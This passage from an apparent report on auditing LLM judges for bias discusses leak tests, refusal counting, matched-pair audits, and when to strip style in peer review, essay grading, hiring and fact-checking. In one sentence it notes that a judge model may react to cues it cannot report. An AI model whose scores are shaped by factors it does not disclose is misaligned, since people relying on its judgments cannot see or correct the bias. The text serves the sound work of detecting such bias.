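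A text can also pass a leak test because the model refuses to guess, even though nothing in the text has been hidden. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reduced open models' accuracy at guessing personal attributes from around 50% to below 5%, partly by adding text that makes a model refuse. This may protect privacy, but a model that refuses to guess an author's race will still grade the author's essay. A leak test should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

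A judge may react to something it can't report, as Claude's recommendations suggested in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues. Even a judge that passes the leak test may penalize style directly. Failing the test doesn't prove bias, because a judge may be able to identify a group and still treat it fairly. An employer therefore needs both the leak test and the matched-pair audit.

### When style is part of what is judged

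In peer review, the judge should assess the research and consider style only where it affects clarity. Removing names and institutions is easy and prevents a proven bias. Rewriting papers is harder to justify. In Desai and colleagues' test, it barely reduced how often models recognized the authors, and it could introduce errors into technical claims. An editor could instead ask a model who wrote each anonymous paper, and send any paper whose authors it identifies to human reviewers.

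In **essay grading**, whether to remove differences in style depends on the subject. An English test is supposed to measure grammar and vocabulary, so removing those differences would remove what is being tested. Equal average scores for every first language would also be the wrong target, because the groups may differ in their command of English. In a history exam, a grader could score the content using a rewritten version and, if the rubric includes language, score the language separately using the original. *Content vs. Form* (2026) similarly uses a model to rewrite essays without changing their content, in order to estimate how much of the score gap between students from different social backgrounds comes from the writing. This works only if the rewriting doesn't also improve the argument.

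In hiring, the same detail can be irrelevant to one job and essential to another. Tan and colleagues left out advertisements that required a particular language, but an employer who needs a Mandarin speaker has to know which languages an applicant speaks. The employer should decide which details are relevant before seeing any applications, and remove the rest. For the warehouse job, any consistent gap between the scores of matched answers is a fault in the judge. For a job writing formal letters in SAE, the employer should test that skill separately and keep it out of the score for experience.

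In political fact-checking, a claim's style should not affect the verdict, but the speaker is often part of the claim. A model can't check "we created 200,000 jobs" without knowing who "we" are and which years the speaker means, and adding this information usually reveals the party. Rewriting a claim in neutral terms can also change what it asserts, as when "migrants" replaces "illegal immigrants". A fact-checker can still remove the speaker from claims that don't depend on one, such as a statement about last year's inflation rate. An audit could attribute each of these claims to politicians from different parties, give the model the same evidence each time, and count how often the verdict changes.
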